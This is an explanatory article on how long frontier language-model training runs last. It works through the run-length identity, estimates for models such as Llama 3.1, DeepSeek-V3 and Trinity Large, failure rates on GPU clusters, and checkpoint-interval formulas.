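# How long frontier AI training runs last, and whether AI-directed research would shorten them

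## What a training run is and what sets its length

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers set these numbers by training the model on enormous amounts of text. After each portion of text, the training software adjusts every parameter slightly so that the model predicts the text a little better. A training run is one continuous training job on a cluster of specialised chips, from the first parameter update to the last. Run length is the calendar time the job takes, including failures and restarts. For frontier models, the most capable of their day, it is usually weeks or months on thousands of chips.

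The length of a training run limits how often a developer can train a model from scratch, and so how quickly AI systems could improve if they directed the research themselves. It also determines how long the developer or an outside inspector has to examine a model while its training can still be stopped.

### What happens during a run

The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the cluster processes them in batches. For each batch, the model predicts every token from the ones before it (the forward pass). The software then measures the error and works back through the network to find which way each parameter should move to reduce it (the backward pass). It moves all the parameters at once to complete one update, and the next batch starts from the new values. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the quantities for a model with 405 billion parameters: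 15.6 trillion tokens, batches that grew from 4 million to 16 million tokens, and a schedule of 1.2 million updates. At the speeds Meta reports, an update on a full-sized batch takes about six seconds.

No single chip could hold such a model. Meta used up to 16,384 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI training). Each group of 128 GPUs held one copy of the model, and 128 groups worked in parallel, each processing 16 stretches of text of 8,192 tokens. The groups pooled their results at every update to keep the copies identical, which is called synchronous training. Meta's engineers found that one slow GPU could hold back thousands of others, and that one failed GPU could force the whole job to restart.

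All of this describes pretraining, the phase in which the model learns to predict text. Post-training covers all later training of the same model. For Llama 3, it meant six rounds of learning from example answers and from people's preferences between answers, and the largest models received at most about 9,000 updates in each pass over the example answers. Developers now put far more into reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever led to success. Reflection, which releases its models openly, pretrained its Beam model for 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs and then, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), ran RL for about four weeks on some 10,500 GPUs, so pretraining is no longer always the longest phase.

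Pretraining and RL also use their time differently. During Beam's RL, between 3.9 and 5.4 GPUs generated attempts for every GPU that trained on them, and generation and training ran at the same time. The length of an RL phase therefore depends on how fast the model produces finished attempts as well as how fast the trainer learns from them. The arithmetic below fits pretraining well but RL only loosely.

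### The run-length identity

One equation ties the length of a run to its causes:

$$\text{run length} = \frac{\text{training compute}}{\text{number of chips} \times \text{rated speed per chip} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{goodput}}$$

The numerator is the amount of arithmetic the run requires, and the denominator is the rate at which the cluster does useful arithmetic. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues popularised a version that estimates the compute used to train a published model from its training time. *DES-LOC* (2025), a paper on training with little communication between machines, solves the same equation for time. Both versions leave out goodput, which matters a lot for large clusters. With goodput included, the equation is true by definition, and any error comes from the inputs.

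**Training compute** is the number of FLOP (arithmetic operations on numbers with fractional parts) used to train a model. *Estimation*, a document from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, explains the usual way to approximate it. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and the backward pass takes twice as many, so compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens. For Llama 3 this gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the figure Meta reports. Mixture-of-experts models, such as Beam, use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, so only the active parameters count.

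**Rated speed** is the number of operations per second that the manufacturer advertises. Chips rarely reach it. *Democratizing AI* (2025) tested plain matrix multiplication, which is close to the ideal task for a GPU, on single processors of two supercomputers. It ran at 90% of rated speed on Perlmutter and 65% on Frontier.

**Utilisation** is the share of rated speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic while training is running. Chips fall short of their rated speed because they wait for data from memory and from one another. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large language-model runs. Utilisation was 38–43% for Llama 3 and only 21% for Beam at full pace.

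**Goodput** is the share of allocated cluster time spent on training progress that is kept. It excludes time spent noticing a failure, restarting the job and redoing work lost since the last checkpoint (a saved copy from which the run can resume). Beam's goodput was 77% over all of pretraining.

The last two factors need to be separated carefully. After each restart, Beam's cluster took most of an hour to regain full speed. Reflection counted this slow period as lower utilisation, which reduced the average from 21% to 18%. Combining the 21% with the 77% would leave out the slow period and underestimate the run's length by about three days.

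The table works the identity through for an invented run with round numbers, and beside it for Beam's pretraining.

| | Invented run | Beam pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 500 billion | 23.4 billion |
| Tokens | 20 trillion | 23.8 trillion |
| Training compute | 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Chips | 20,000 | 6,144 |
| Rated speed per chip (trillion FLOP per second) | 1,000 | 2,250 |
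| Utilisation | 40% | 18% |
| Goodput | 90% | 77% |
| Run length by the identity | 96 days | 20 days |

In the invented run, 20,000 chips would finish in 35 days at their rated speed. At 40% utilisation they would take 87 days, and failures would bring the total to 96. Low utilisation and failures account for nearly two thirds of the run's length.

For Beam, the identity gives a run length 8% short of the recorded 21.9 days. Reflection used the cluster for other purposes for about as long as the gap, 1.7 days, though its published table seems to count that time in the 77% already. The utilisation of 18% could also be off by half a point because of rounding, which would move the answer by about half a day. An 8% error is small compared with the uncertainty about most frontier runs, whose developers publish few of these numbers.

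### Length as a choice

The identity gives a run's length only after a developer has chosen how much compute to use and on how many chips. Developers often work in the opposite direction, from chips and time to compute. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which shaped how developers balance model size against data, observes that developers usually know in advance how many chips they will have and for how long, and that they can typically train such large models only once.

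The length of the training run for the open model BLOOM was set before the model's size. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) describes how BLOOM's planners started with an 18-week grant on a fixed part of a French supercomputer. They kept four of its 52 machines as spares, which left 384 GPUs and 1.16 million GPU-hours. They assumed 100 trillion useful operations per second from each GPU, took off roughly a tenth for downtime and other losses, and calculated that the remaining compute could train a model of at most 392 billion parameters. They settled on 176 billion. Meta likewise started with a compute budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and its experiments on smaller models then pointed to about 402 billion parameters.

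The developer of the invented run has the same freedom. If 96 days is too long, it can stop at 60 with about 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or use some 32,000 chips to reach the full amount in that time. It can also change the plan partway through, since Epoch AI believes that, with engineering effort, developers can add newly acquired chips to a run in progress. Epoch AI's breakdown of the growth in frontier training compute found that the number of chips had grown about 1.7-fold a year, training time 1.5-fold and speed per chip 1.4-fold, while utilisation had barely changed. Longer runs were therefore a substantial part of how developers got more compute, though the hardware did not require them.

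### Floor and ceiling

The choice of run length has a lower and an upper limit, which people often confuse. The lower limit is the shortest time in which the available chips can do a given amount of training. The upper limit is the length beyond which starting later, with better chips and algorithms, would produce a better model by the same date.

Chip supply is the most obvious limit on how short a run can be. If the invented developer can get at most 40,000 chips, the identity gives a run of 48 days, half the original length, provided that the other factors stay the same. But utilisation can fall as chips are added. When Meta went from 8,192 GPUs to 16,384, utilisation fell from 43% to 41%, because the batch stayed the same size and each group of chips had less of it to work on. A similar drop for the invented developer, from 40% to 38%, would make its run 51 days.

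The other cause is that updates come in sequence. Each one starts from the parameters the last one produced, so more chips can make an update faster but cannot make two successive updates happen together. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) derives a hard minimum from the delay in sending data between chips:

$$\text{run length} \geq 4 \times L \times t_L \times \frac{D}{b}$$

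Here $L$ is the number of layers in the network, $t_L$ the delay, $D$ the number of tokens and $b$ the batch size, so $D/b$ is the number of updates. Llama 3 had 126 layers and 1.2 million updates, and Meta mentions network delays of up to tens of microseconds. With a delay of 30 microseconds, the minimum is about five hours. No developer comes near that, because it would take a cluster so large that nearly all its chips sat idle. In practice, the minimum depends on how many chips a developer has and how many it is willing to leave idle, and for today's large runs it is weeks longer than five hours.

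Hardware failures lengthen a run and so raise the minimum time it can take. *MoFa* (2025), a model for predicting training performance, calculates a run's duration as the sum of effective training time, the first start-up, recovery from failures and checkpoint saving. Only the first advances the training. Recovery includes finding the faulty part, and *SCOUT* (2026), a paper on locating such faults, points out that the whole cluster does no useful work until engineers or their software know what to repair and which checkpoint is sound. If goodput in the invented run fell from 90% to 75%, the run would take 116 days instead of 96. Adding chips to shorten the run also adds parts that can fail, and in synchronous training any one of them can stop the rest.

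The ceiling on the length of a training run comes from improvements in algorithms and chips, not from what the cluster can manage. Suppose the compute needed for a given quality of model falls threefold each year, which is Epoch AI's middle estimate of algorithmic progress. One developer trains for two years with today's methods. Another, with an identical cluster, waits a year and then trains for one year with the new methods, so both finish on the same day. The second does half as many operations, but each is worth three of the first developer's. Its model has therefore had one and a half times the effective compute (training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms), which means the first developer's run was too long. Counting better chips as well, Epoch AI puts the ceiling at about nine months on recent trends.

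A developer can exceed the ceiling and get a worse model than it could have had, but it cannot go below the floor. Faster algorithmic progress lowers the ceiling, while the floor for a given amount of compute falls only with more chips, faster chips, or less wasted chip time.

If a model needs enough compute, even the shortest possible run on the available chips can be longer than the longest run worth doing. A run with ten times the compute of the hypothetical one would take more than two and a half years on the same 20,000 chips. Its developer would do better to train a smaller model now, or to wait until it has the roughly 70,000 chips needed to finish in nine months.

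## How to estimate a run's length from public figures

An outsider estimating a run's length has to rely on the figures in technical reports, model web pages and interviews. The best figure is the developer's stated duration. If there isn't one, the outsider can divide the GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour) by the number of chips. If the GPU-hours aren't public, the last resort is to estimate the training compute and apply the identity.

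A stated duration is accurate to within about 10 per cent once it is clear what it covers. Division usually underestimates the run's length, by up to a third. The identity is accurate to within a few per cent when the developer has published the cluster's real speed, but it can be wrong by a factor of three or more if utilisation is guessed.

### Stated durations

*What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, sets a sensible standard. Developers should give both the continuous time and the hardware hours, and should make clear what the time covers, for example training alone or training plus the safety testing that followed. The time needs only one significant figure, so "two months" could mean 45 to 75 days.

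Some developers meet this standard. *EngGPT2* (2026), the report on a small model trained on at most 512 GPUs, gives about 23 days and 235,000 GPU-hours for pretraining, with separate figures for each later phase. More often, a stated duration comes with a condition. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) gives "effective" times of 36 and 49 days for models of 2 and 7 billion parameters, but hardware failures on a new cluster made the real runs slightly longer. Its 215 days for a 40-billion-parameter model was a forecast, because that model was still training. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open 70-billion-parameter model, gives about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, which is the developers' estimate of how long the training would realistically take once the production set-up was working. Their own run had lost time to early performance problems and failures.

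If a source gives both a run's duration and its GPU-hours, dividing the GPU-hours by the number of hours in the run gives the average number of GPUs it would have needed. For example, the technology site Notebookcheck reported that Meta pretrained Llama 3.1 405B in 54 days, using 39.3 million GPU-hours. That would have taken about 30,000 GPUs, but Meta used at most 16,384, so the two figures cannot both be right. The 54 days come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, where they are the period over which Meta's engineers counted interruptions, which they called a snapshot, and not the length of pretraining.

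### Dividing GPU-hours by chips

The GPU-hours that Notebookcheck quoted were the total for three models. Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page that lists the training time of each model in the family, gives 30.84 million for the 405-billion-parameter model, 7.0 million for the 70-billion one and 1.46 million for the smallest. For the largest model, then:

$$\frac{30.84 \text{ million GPU-hours}}{16{,}384 \text{ GPUs} \times 24 \text{ hours}} = 78 \text{ days}$$

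The run may have been longer or shorter than 78 days. Meta trained on "up to" 16,384 GPUs, and its list of configurations includes one with 8,192, so any time spent on the smaller number would make the run longer. But the GPU-hours are for training the model as a whole and may include some post-training, which would make pretraining shorter. Either way, the 54-day snapshot covers only about two thirds of the run.

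The Chinese developer DeepSeek published a fuller breakdown for its model V3. According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower links between chips. That is 54 days, and the similarity to Meta's snapshot is a coincidence. Extending the model to longer texts took another 119,000 GPU-hours, or 2.4 days, and post-training took 5,000, or two and a half hours on the full cluster. The total is 57 days. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a report on building checks into AI chips, gives 56.

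DeepSeek's total of 2.664 million GPU-hours looks like an estimate from a steady training speed rather than a record of cluster time. DeepSeek also reports 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, and multiplying that by 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly 2.664 million. If so, the total leaves out any time lost to failures. That loss cannot have been more than about a week, since DeepSeek says pretraining took less than two months.

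For other models, both duration and GPU-hours are public, which makes it possible to measure how far division goes wrong:

- **EngGPT2, pretraining:** 235,000 GPU-hours over 512 GPUs gives 19 days, against 23 reported. The cluster grew to 512 GPUs during the phase, and the average was about 426.
- **EngGPT2, long-text phase:** 2,000 GPU-hours over the same maximum gives four hours, against about 20 reported.
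- **Apertus:** about 6 million GPU-hours over 4,096 GPUs gives 61 days, against the developers' 90. Their GPU-hours leave out failures, downtime and the time spent loading the model.

All three answers are too short, because GPU-hours tend to cover only productive time and developers tend to advertise their maximum chip count. What a ledger includes can also vary by row. The one in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), on a model for Indian languages, leaves out discarded runs and retries, but its entry for the long-text stage covers all allocated cluster time, including start-up and recovery. It is safest to treat GPU-hours divided by chip count as the run's minimum length.

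### Estimating the compute

If a developer publishes neither days nor GPU-hours, the identity still works with tokens, active parameters, chips and speed. Llama 3.1 405B is a good test because Meta reports all the figures needed. Its 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take 67 days on 16,384 GPUs, each doing 400 trillion useful operations per second. Meta spent more than 90% of elapsed time on useful training, so the calendar length was at most about 75 days, which is 4% below the 78 days found by dividing GPU-hours by the number of GPUs.

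The shortcut of 6 × parameters × tokens slightly understates compute because it leaves out part of the computation for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. NVIDIA's benchmarking guide for this model gives 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for a sequence of 8,192 tokens, 9% more than the shortcut. With NVIDIA's count, the estimated run length is 81 days. The Apertus developers' own total is also higher than the shortcut's, by 7%. These errors are small compared with those in the other inputs.

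Most developers do not report a speed, and then the estimator has to choose a utilisation. Epoch AI's typical range of 30–50%, applied to DeepSeek-V3, gives 38 to 63 days before any downtime. The 54 days from division fall inside that range, but it is wide, and two easy mistakes would push the answer far outside it:

- **Counting the wrong parameters.** DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them on each token. Using the total would multiply the answer by 18 and turn a two-month run into one of more than two years.
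- **Using the wrong rated speed.** Nvidia rates the H100 at 989 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion for 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek did part of its arithmetic in 8 bits. An estimator who took the higher speed and kept the same utilisation range would get 19 to 31 days.

The last method can do badly on a recent design such as Trinity Large, an open-weight model that the American start-up Arcee AI released in 2026. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes pretraining on 17 trillion tokens with 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips. The model has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion per token, so the shortcut gives 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If a B300 has the same rated speed as Beam's chips, 2,250 trillion operations per second, a utilisation of 30–50% implies a run of 7 to 11 days. Lucas Atkins, Arcee's chief technology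 officer, told VentureBeat that the run took 33 days.

Part of the gap arises because the shortcut leaves out attention. Attention adds little in a dense model like Llama, but roughly 30% in Trinity, because so few of Trinity's other parameters are active. The rest of the gap must come from slow or idle chips. Models like Trinity send each token to a few "expert" blocks spread over many chips, and the traffic between them takes time. The hardware was also new. Sirovatka and colleagues had recurring GPU faults until firmware updates reduced them, and had to try several versions of their training software to find one that ran well on the B300. Using Beam's figures of 18% utilisation and 77% goodput would have given an estimate of 24 days. For a sparse model on new chips, those figures are a better starting point than the usual 30–50%, though the estimate is still too short here.

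A model's reported cost is a poor basis for estimating how long its training run lasted. The Decoder reported a cost of roughly $20 million for Trinity Large. Spread over 33 days on 2,048 GPUs, that is about $12 per GPU-hour, while DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour for its older chips. The $20 million presumably paid for much more than the final run. Attributing all of it to pretraining at, say, $4 per GPU-hour would give an estimate of more than three months.

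Sometimes a run's length can't be estimated from public figures. DeepSeek trained the larger of its V4 models on 33 trillion tokens with 49 billion active parameters, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which works out to about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The report's account of pretraining gives neither the number of chips nor their speed. At V3's speed per GPU, the run would have taken 160 days on the 2,048 GPUs used for V3 or 33 days on 10,000, and the public figures are consistent with both.

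### Known run lengths

The table collects the pretraining lengths worked out or quoted so far, with Beam's for comparison.

| Model | Published | Chips | Pretraining length | Where the length comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | up to 16,384 | about 78 days | GPU-hours divided by chips |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 2,048 | about 54 days | GPU-hours divided by chips; developer stated "less than two months" |
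| Salamandra 7B | 2025 | – | 49 days | Stated, without interruptions |
| Salamandra 40B | 2025 | – | about 215 days | Developers' forecast during the run |
| Apertus 70B | 2025 | 4,096 | about 90 days | Developers' estimate for a run with overheads |
| Trinity Large | 2026 | 2,048 | 33 days | Stated by the developer |
| EngGPT2 | 2026 | up to 512 | about 23 days | Stated |
| Beam | 2026 | 6,144 | 21.9 days | Stated |

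A run's length is a poor guide to the model's size. Salamandra's 7-billion-parameter model took more than twice as long to train as Beam, which used far more chips. Faster chips also shorten runs. Atkins thought Trinity Large would probably have taken two to three months on the generation of chips before the B300.

### Are runs still getting longer?

The best evidence on the trend in how long training runs last is Epoch AI's analysis of 38 frontier language models. Epoch took models released after 2020 that were among the five largest by training compute when published, and kept those with an estimate of training duration. It fitted a straight line to the logarithm of duration against publication date and found that training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year, doubling roughly every two years. To see how much the result depended on individual models, it refitted the line to many random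 resamples of the data, and 90% of the fits gave growth of 1.3-fold to 1.5-fold a year.

Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, and its breakdown of compute growth gives about the same share of yearly doublings. The share looks smaller since 2020. In a version of the analysis on one of Epoch's preview sites, *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, frontier compute grows 4.8-fold a year. Training time growing 1.4-fold a year would account for only about a fifth of those doublings.

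The data in the same version are thin, with estimates of both compute and duration for only 19 of 42 frontier models. For those 19, the compute each cluster could have supplied in a full year grew 3.2-fold annually, with a 90% interval of 2.3 to 4.3. Dividing 4.8 by 3.2 gives 1.5-fold annual growth in duration, close to the published figure, but the interval is also consistent with anything from almost no lengthening to a doubling every year. The durations are also estimates, and those made by dividing GPU-hours are likely to be too short.

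The 2026 runs in the table are shorter than the trend predicts, but they are too small to test it. If Llama's 78 days had grown 1.4-fold a year, a comparable run in 2026 would last about five months, and Epoch AI expects the trend to reach its nine-month ceiling around 2027. Trinity Large, EngGPT2 and Beam each finished pretraining in about a month or less. Even Beam, with the most training compute of the three, had less than a tenth of Llama's, and Epoch AI's sample contains only the five largest models at any given time. These runs show that a developer with modern chips can pretrain a capable open model in weeks. Only the largest laboratories' own figures could show whether their runs kept lengthening into 2026.

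### Where a run ends

A run's length is also harder to estimate than it was in 2024, because pretraining is a shrinking part of the work. Pretraining used 93% of EngGPT2's GPU-hours, but its 23 days were little more than half the calendar time. The long-text phase took another day, a further round of training on a smaller group of machines took seven, and fine-tuning and alignment took about ten. If the phases followed one another without gaps, the model was in training for 41 days. An estimate from GPU-hours alone would miss most of the last 17 days, because the later phases used few chips.

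For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialists from one base model, in areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, each with its own fine-tuning and RL. It then trained a single model to imitate the specialists, a method called distillation. A developer can train several specialists at the same time, which can shorten the schedule by weeks without reducing the total compute. You therefore can't work out how long such a schedule took by dividing total compute by the speed of the cluster.

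Repeated post-training also makes it unclear when a model's training began. A developer can release a better version of the same base model every few months after more RL. Suppose Reflection gave Beam a second four-week round of RL and released the result as a new model. Its training time would be four weeks counting only the new round, eight counting both rounds, and eleven counting pretraining as well. A database with one duration per model can list only one of these figures. If developers switch from new base models to further RL on old ones, recorded durations could level off or fall even if pretraining runs stayed as long as before. The Indian-language model is an extreme case, since its developers continued training an existing model and counted the hours of the stages they added.

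This shift is also the most likely reason OpenAI's GPT-5 reportedly used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. In the older recipe, RL used so little compute that a developer could scale it up many times without adding much to the total. DeepSeek-V3's whole post-training took 5,000 GPU-hours, against 2.664 million for pretraining. A hundredfold increase in post-training would have added ten days on the same cluster, whereas pretraining with ten times the compute would have taken a year and a half. A developer that expects similar gains from either option will choose more RL on a smaller base model, and total compute can then fall from one generation to the next.

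The saving lasts only while RL uses little compute compared with pretraining. Beam's RL used about twice as many GPU-days as its pretraining. A developer with that ratio can no longer increase RL compute a hundredfold without a much larger cluster or a much longer run.

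## How to work out the time lost to hardware failures

Goodput, the last factor in the run-length identity, depends on how often something stops a run and how much time each stop wastes. Published records give a rough rate of interruptions. A formula from 1974 gives the highest goodput a developer can reach at that rate, and a division converts this into days added to the run.

### Why one fault stops the whole run

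When a GPU fails in synchronous training, the others in its group lack its piece of the model, and every group waits for results that never arrive. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes the usual remedy, as used to train K2, an open model with 65 billion parameters, on 480 GPUs. After any failure, the developers replaced the broken machine with one of four spares and relaunched the entire job from the latest checkpoint.

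Larger clusters stop more often. Suppose each GPU, together with its share of the cables, memory and host computers, causes an interruption once every $m$ hours on average, whatever the others do. In a cluster of $N$ GPUs, the mean time between interruptions is then

$$M = \frac{m}{N}$$

so doubling the number of GPUs halves the time between stops. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) gives a sense of the scale: one day on 4,096 GPUs adds up to more than 11 years of use for a single GPU. A fault that strikes a GPU only once in 11 years would therefore stop that run about once a day.

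The rule is approximate because a software bug can stop a small cluster as easily as a large one, and because new hardware tends to fail more often until engineers have removed the weak parts.

### OPT-175B and Llama 3

The fullest early record comes from OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter model that Meta trained on 992 GPUs between November 2021 and January 2022. Meta published the on-call engineers' 114-page logbook. The accompanying paper, *OPT* (2022), reports at least 35 manual restarts and more than 100 replaced machines over two months. During each manual restart, training paused while engineers tested the machines to find the faulty ones. The number of replaced machines far exceeded the number of manual restarts, so the developers estimated that another 70 or more restarts had happened automatically. That makes at least 105 restarts, or about one every 14 hours. Interruptions were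 more frequent in some periods. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, counts over 40 in one two-week stretch, or about one every eight hours.

*OPT-175B*, a web page of notes on the run, divides the model's training compute by the cluster's speed and concludes that the cluster was training for only 52–59% of the time. This estimate is probably a little low, because it uses the highest speed Meta reported, so any slower training counts as downtime. Hardware was also only part of the trouble, as the model's prediction error sometimes shot up and the engineers then went back to an earlier checkpoint and continued with smaller parameter adjustments. If the 105 restarts had caused all the missing time, each would have accounted for five to seven hours of it.

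By 2024, Meta was training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs. Over 54 days it counted 466 interruptions, of which 47 were planned for maintenance or changes of settings and 419 were unexpected. Meta attributes about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. GPU problems were the largest category. Meta puts them at 58.7% of unexpected interruptions, but the counts in its breakdown add up to 268 of 419, or 64%. Software bugs caused 54.

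Llama 3's run stopped about five times as often as OPT's, yet Meta spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training. With one interruption every 2.8 hours, a loss of under 10% means each interruption took up less than 17 minutes on average, including the lost work and a share of the time spent saving checkpoints. That is roughly a twentieth of the time lost per stop in OPT's run. Only three of the interruptions needed much manual work.

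### GPU-hours per interruption

To carry Llama 3's record over to clusters of other sizes, divide the GPU-hours in the snapshot by the unexpected interruptions:

$$m = \frac{54 \times 24 \times 16{,}384}{419} \approx 50{,}000 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

One GPU would work continuously for nearly six years between interruptions. At that rate, a run on 16,384 GPUs would be interrupted every three hours, and a run on 100,000 GPUs every half hour.

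This rate comes from one developer on one cluster, and other rates differ widely. The table compares Meta's two runs with figures from *BLOOM* (2022), K2's developers, the survey, and earlier work quoted in *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

| Run or source | GPUs | What the operators counted | GPU-hours per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 384 | 1–2 GPU failures a week | 32,000–65,000 |
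| K2 | 480 | hardware trouble almost every week | about 80,000 |
| OPT-175B | 992 | at least 105 restarts in two months | at most about 14,000 |
| Acme, a GPU cluster | over 1,000 | a failure every 1–2 days | 24,000–48,000 |
| Earlier work quoted by Li and colleagues | 1,024 | a failure every 7.9 hours | 8,000 |
| Llama 3 | up to 16,384 | 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days | 50,000 |

The estimates differ partly because BLOOM's developers counted only failed GPUs, while Meta counted anything unexpected that stopped the run. The rest of the difference comes from the age of the hardware and how well its operators maintained it. For a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, the estimates range from one interruption every five minutes to one every 48 minutes, so the half-hour figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

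An estimate based on network links also gives half an hour, but the agreement is a coincidence. *MCCL* (Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues, 2026) repeats a calculation that assumes each link between a machine and its network switch lasts five years on average. With one link per GPU, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first failure in under half an hour. The same assumption would give about 480 link failures in 54 days on Llama 3's cluster, but Meta recorded 35 interruptions from switches and cables and seven from network cards. Links drop out briefly much more often than they fail permanently, about 33 times as often in an industry projection reproduced in *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026). A cluster whose software cannot keep running through a short drop would stop far more often than Meta's did.

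### How often to save a checkpoint

Training pauses while a checkpoint is saved, so frequent saves waste time, but the longer a developer waits between them, the more work it loses at each interruption. John Young's 1974 paper, *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, gives a formula for estimating the best interval, and operators of large computers have used it ever since.

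Let $\tau$ be the training time between two saves, $\delta$ the length of the pause and $M$ the mean time between interruptions. Each stretch of training costs one pause, which is a share $\delta/\tau$ of the time. An interruption destroys whatever the cluster has done since the last save. On average that is half an interval, because the interruption is equally likely to come early or late in it. *Checkpointing vs. Migration for Post-Petascale Machines* (2009) points out that this average holds for any pattern of failures, provided that the timing of the saves has nothing to do with them. The share of time lost is therefore

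$$\text{loss} = \frac{\delta}{\tau} + \frac{\tau}{2M}$$

The first term falls as the interval grows and the second rises. The loss is smallest where its slope is zero, which means $\delta/\tau^2 = 1/(2M)$, and so

$$\tau_{\text{best}} = \sqrt{2\,\delta M} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{smallest loss} = \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{M}}$$

At the best interval, the run loses exactly as much time to pauses as to repeated work.

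If each save pauses training for one minute and interruptions come every three hours, as on Llama 3's cluster, the developer should save every 19 minutes and will lose about 10% of the time. With 30 minutes between interruptions, it should save about every eight minutes and will lose about 26%. Making interruptions six times as frequent multiplies the loss by only about two and a half, because the loss grows with the square root of the interruption rate.

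Missing the best interval between saves adds little lost time. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) applies the formula to a real run on 480 GPUs, where each save paused training for about 18 seconds and interruptions came 56 hours apart. The best interval was 45 minutes. For most of the run the operators saved about every 134 minutes, three times as long, which raised the expected loss from 1.3% to 2.2%. The half-interval assumption predicts that each stop would destroy 1.1 hours of work at that interval, and 23 abnormal stops destroyed 0.98 hours each on average. The losses were uneven, though, partly because some of the stops were operators ending a session just after a save.

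The pause $\delta$ is shorter than the time needed to write the whole checkpoint. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) explains that large systems copy the model's state in seconds, then write it to storage in the background over several minutes while training continues. One minute is therefore a pessimistic pause for a well-run cluster. But a background save protects no work until it is complete. If writing takes three minutes, an interruption destroys, on average, half an interval of work plus those three minutes, and the developer can hardly save more often than every three minutes. With a five-second pause and 30 minutes between interruptions, saving back to back would still lose about 18%, compared with 26% for a one-minute pause.

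### Restart time and the limits of the formula

Young's calculation leaves out the time a run takes to restart. If each restart takes $R$, the loss grows by $R/M$, since the cluster restarts once in every $M$. A ten-minute restart adds about 6 percentage points when interruptions come every three hours, for a total of about 16%. When they come every 30 minutes, it adds 33 points, for a total of 59%.

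Only the first of these totals is sound. *Optimal Checkpointing Period* (2013) says that the formula requires the save, the downtime and the recovery to be short compared with the time between failures. The second total fails this condition, because ten minutes is not short compared with 30. As interruptions become more frequent, the formula eventually gives an impossible loss of more than 100%. A refinement by Daly, summarised in *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (2015), replaces $M$ with $M + R$ under the square root. This lengthens the best interval slightly, but the refined formula is also an approximation for rare failures.

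For frequent interruptions, it is better to calculate the expected time directly. If they strike at random at a constant rate, getting through $\tau + \delta$ minutes without one takes $M(e^{(\tau+\delta)/M} - 1)$ minutes on average, counting the failed attempts. Adding restarts, which an interruption can also cut short, multiplies this by $e^{R/M}$. Goodput is then the useful time divided by the expected time:

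$$\text{goodput} = \frac{\tau}{M\,e^{R/M}\left(e^{(\tau+\delta)/M} - 1\right)}$$

The table compares the two methods for a one-minute pause, a ten-minute restart and 50,000 GPU-hours per interruption.

| GPUs | Time between interruptions | Loss by the simple formula | Loss by the direct calculation | Run length multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 hours | 3% | 3% | 1.03 |
| 16,384 | 3 hours | 16% | 15% | 1.18 |
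| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 59% | 45% | 1.8 |
| 200,000 | 15 minutes | 103% | 65% | 2.9 |

The simple formula is accurate enough for clusters up to about the size of Llama 3's. It overestimates the lost time at 100,000 GPUs and is useless at 200,000. The direct calculation assumes a constant failure rate, so it would not hold if failures came in bursts.

At these sizes, restart time matters more than save time. With 30 minutes between interruptions, cutting the restart from ten minutes to two would reduce the loss from 45% to about 29%. Eliminating the save pause would still leave a 28% loss from the ten-minute restarts. This is why developers of very large clusters put so much work into faster recovery.

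### Faults that do not stop the run

Some faults slow training without interrupting it, so a count of interruptions misses them. For example, a network link may keep working at a fraction of its speed and hold back the whole job. When Ferrero and colleagues simulated 16 GPUs and slowed one GPU's link by 50–88%, data exchange across all 16 fell to the speed of that link. Congestion faults of this kind last 72 minutes on average, according to earlier measurements they cite. In the run-length identity, this slowdown counts as lower utilisation, because the cluster is still training.

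Silent data corruption is harder to deal with because a defective chip produces a wrong number without any error message, and training continues. The cause may be wear or a manufacturing flaw that testing missed, and the fault may appear only at certain temperatures or voltages. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) explains why the damage varies. Flipping one of the bits that set a number's magnitude can turn 3.141 into 3,248, while flipping one of its last bits changes almost nothing. An error in a value that the model uses once disappears afterwards, but an error in the calculated parameter adjustments goes straight into the model.

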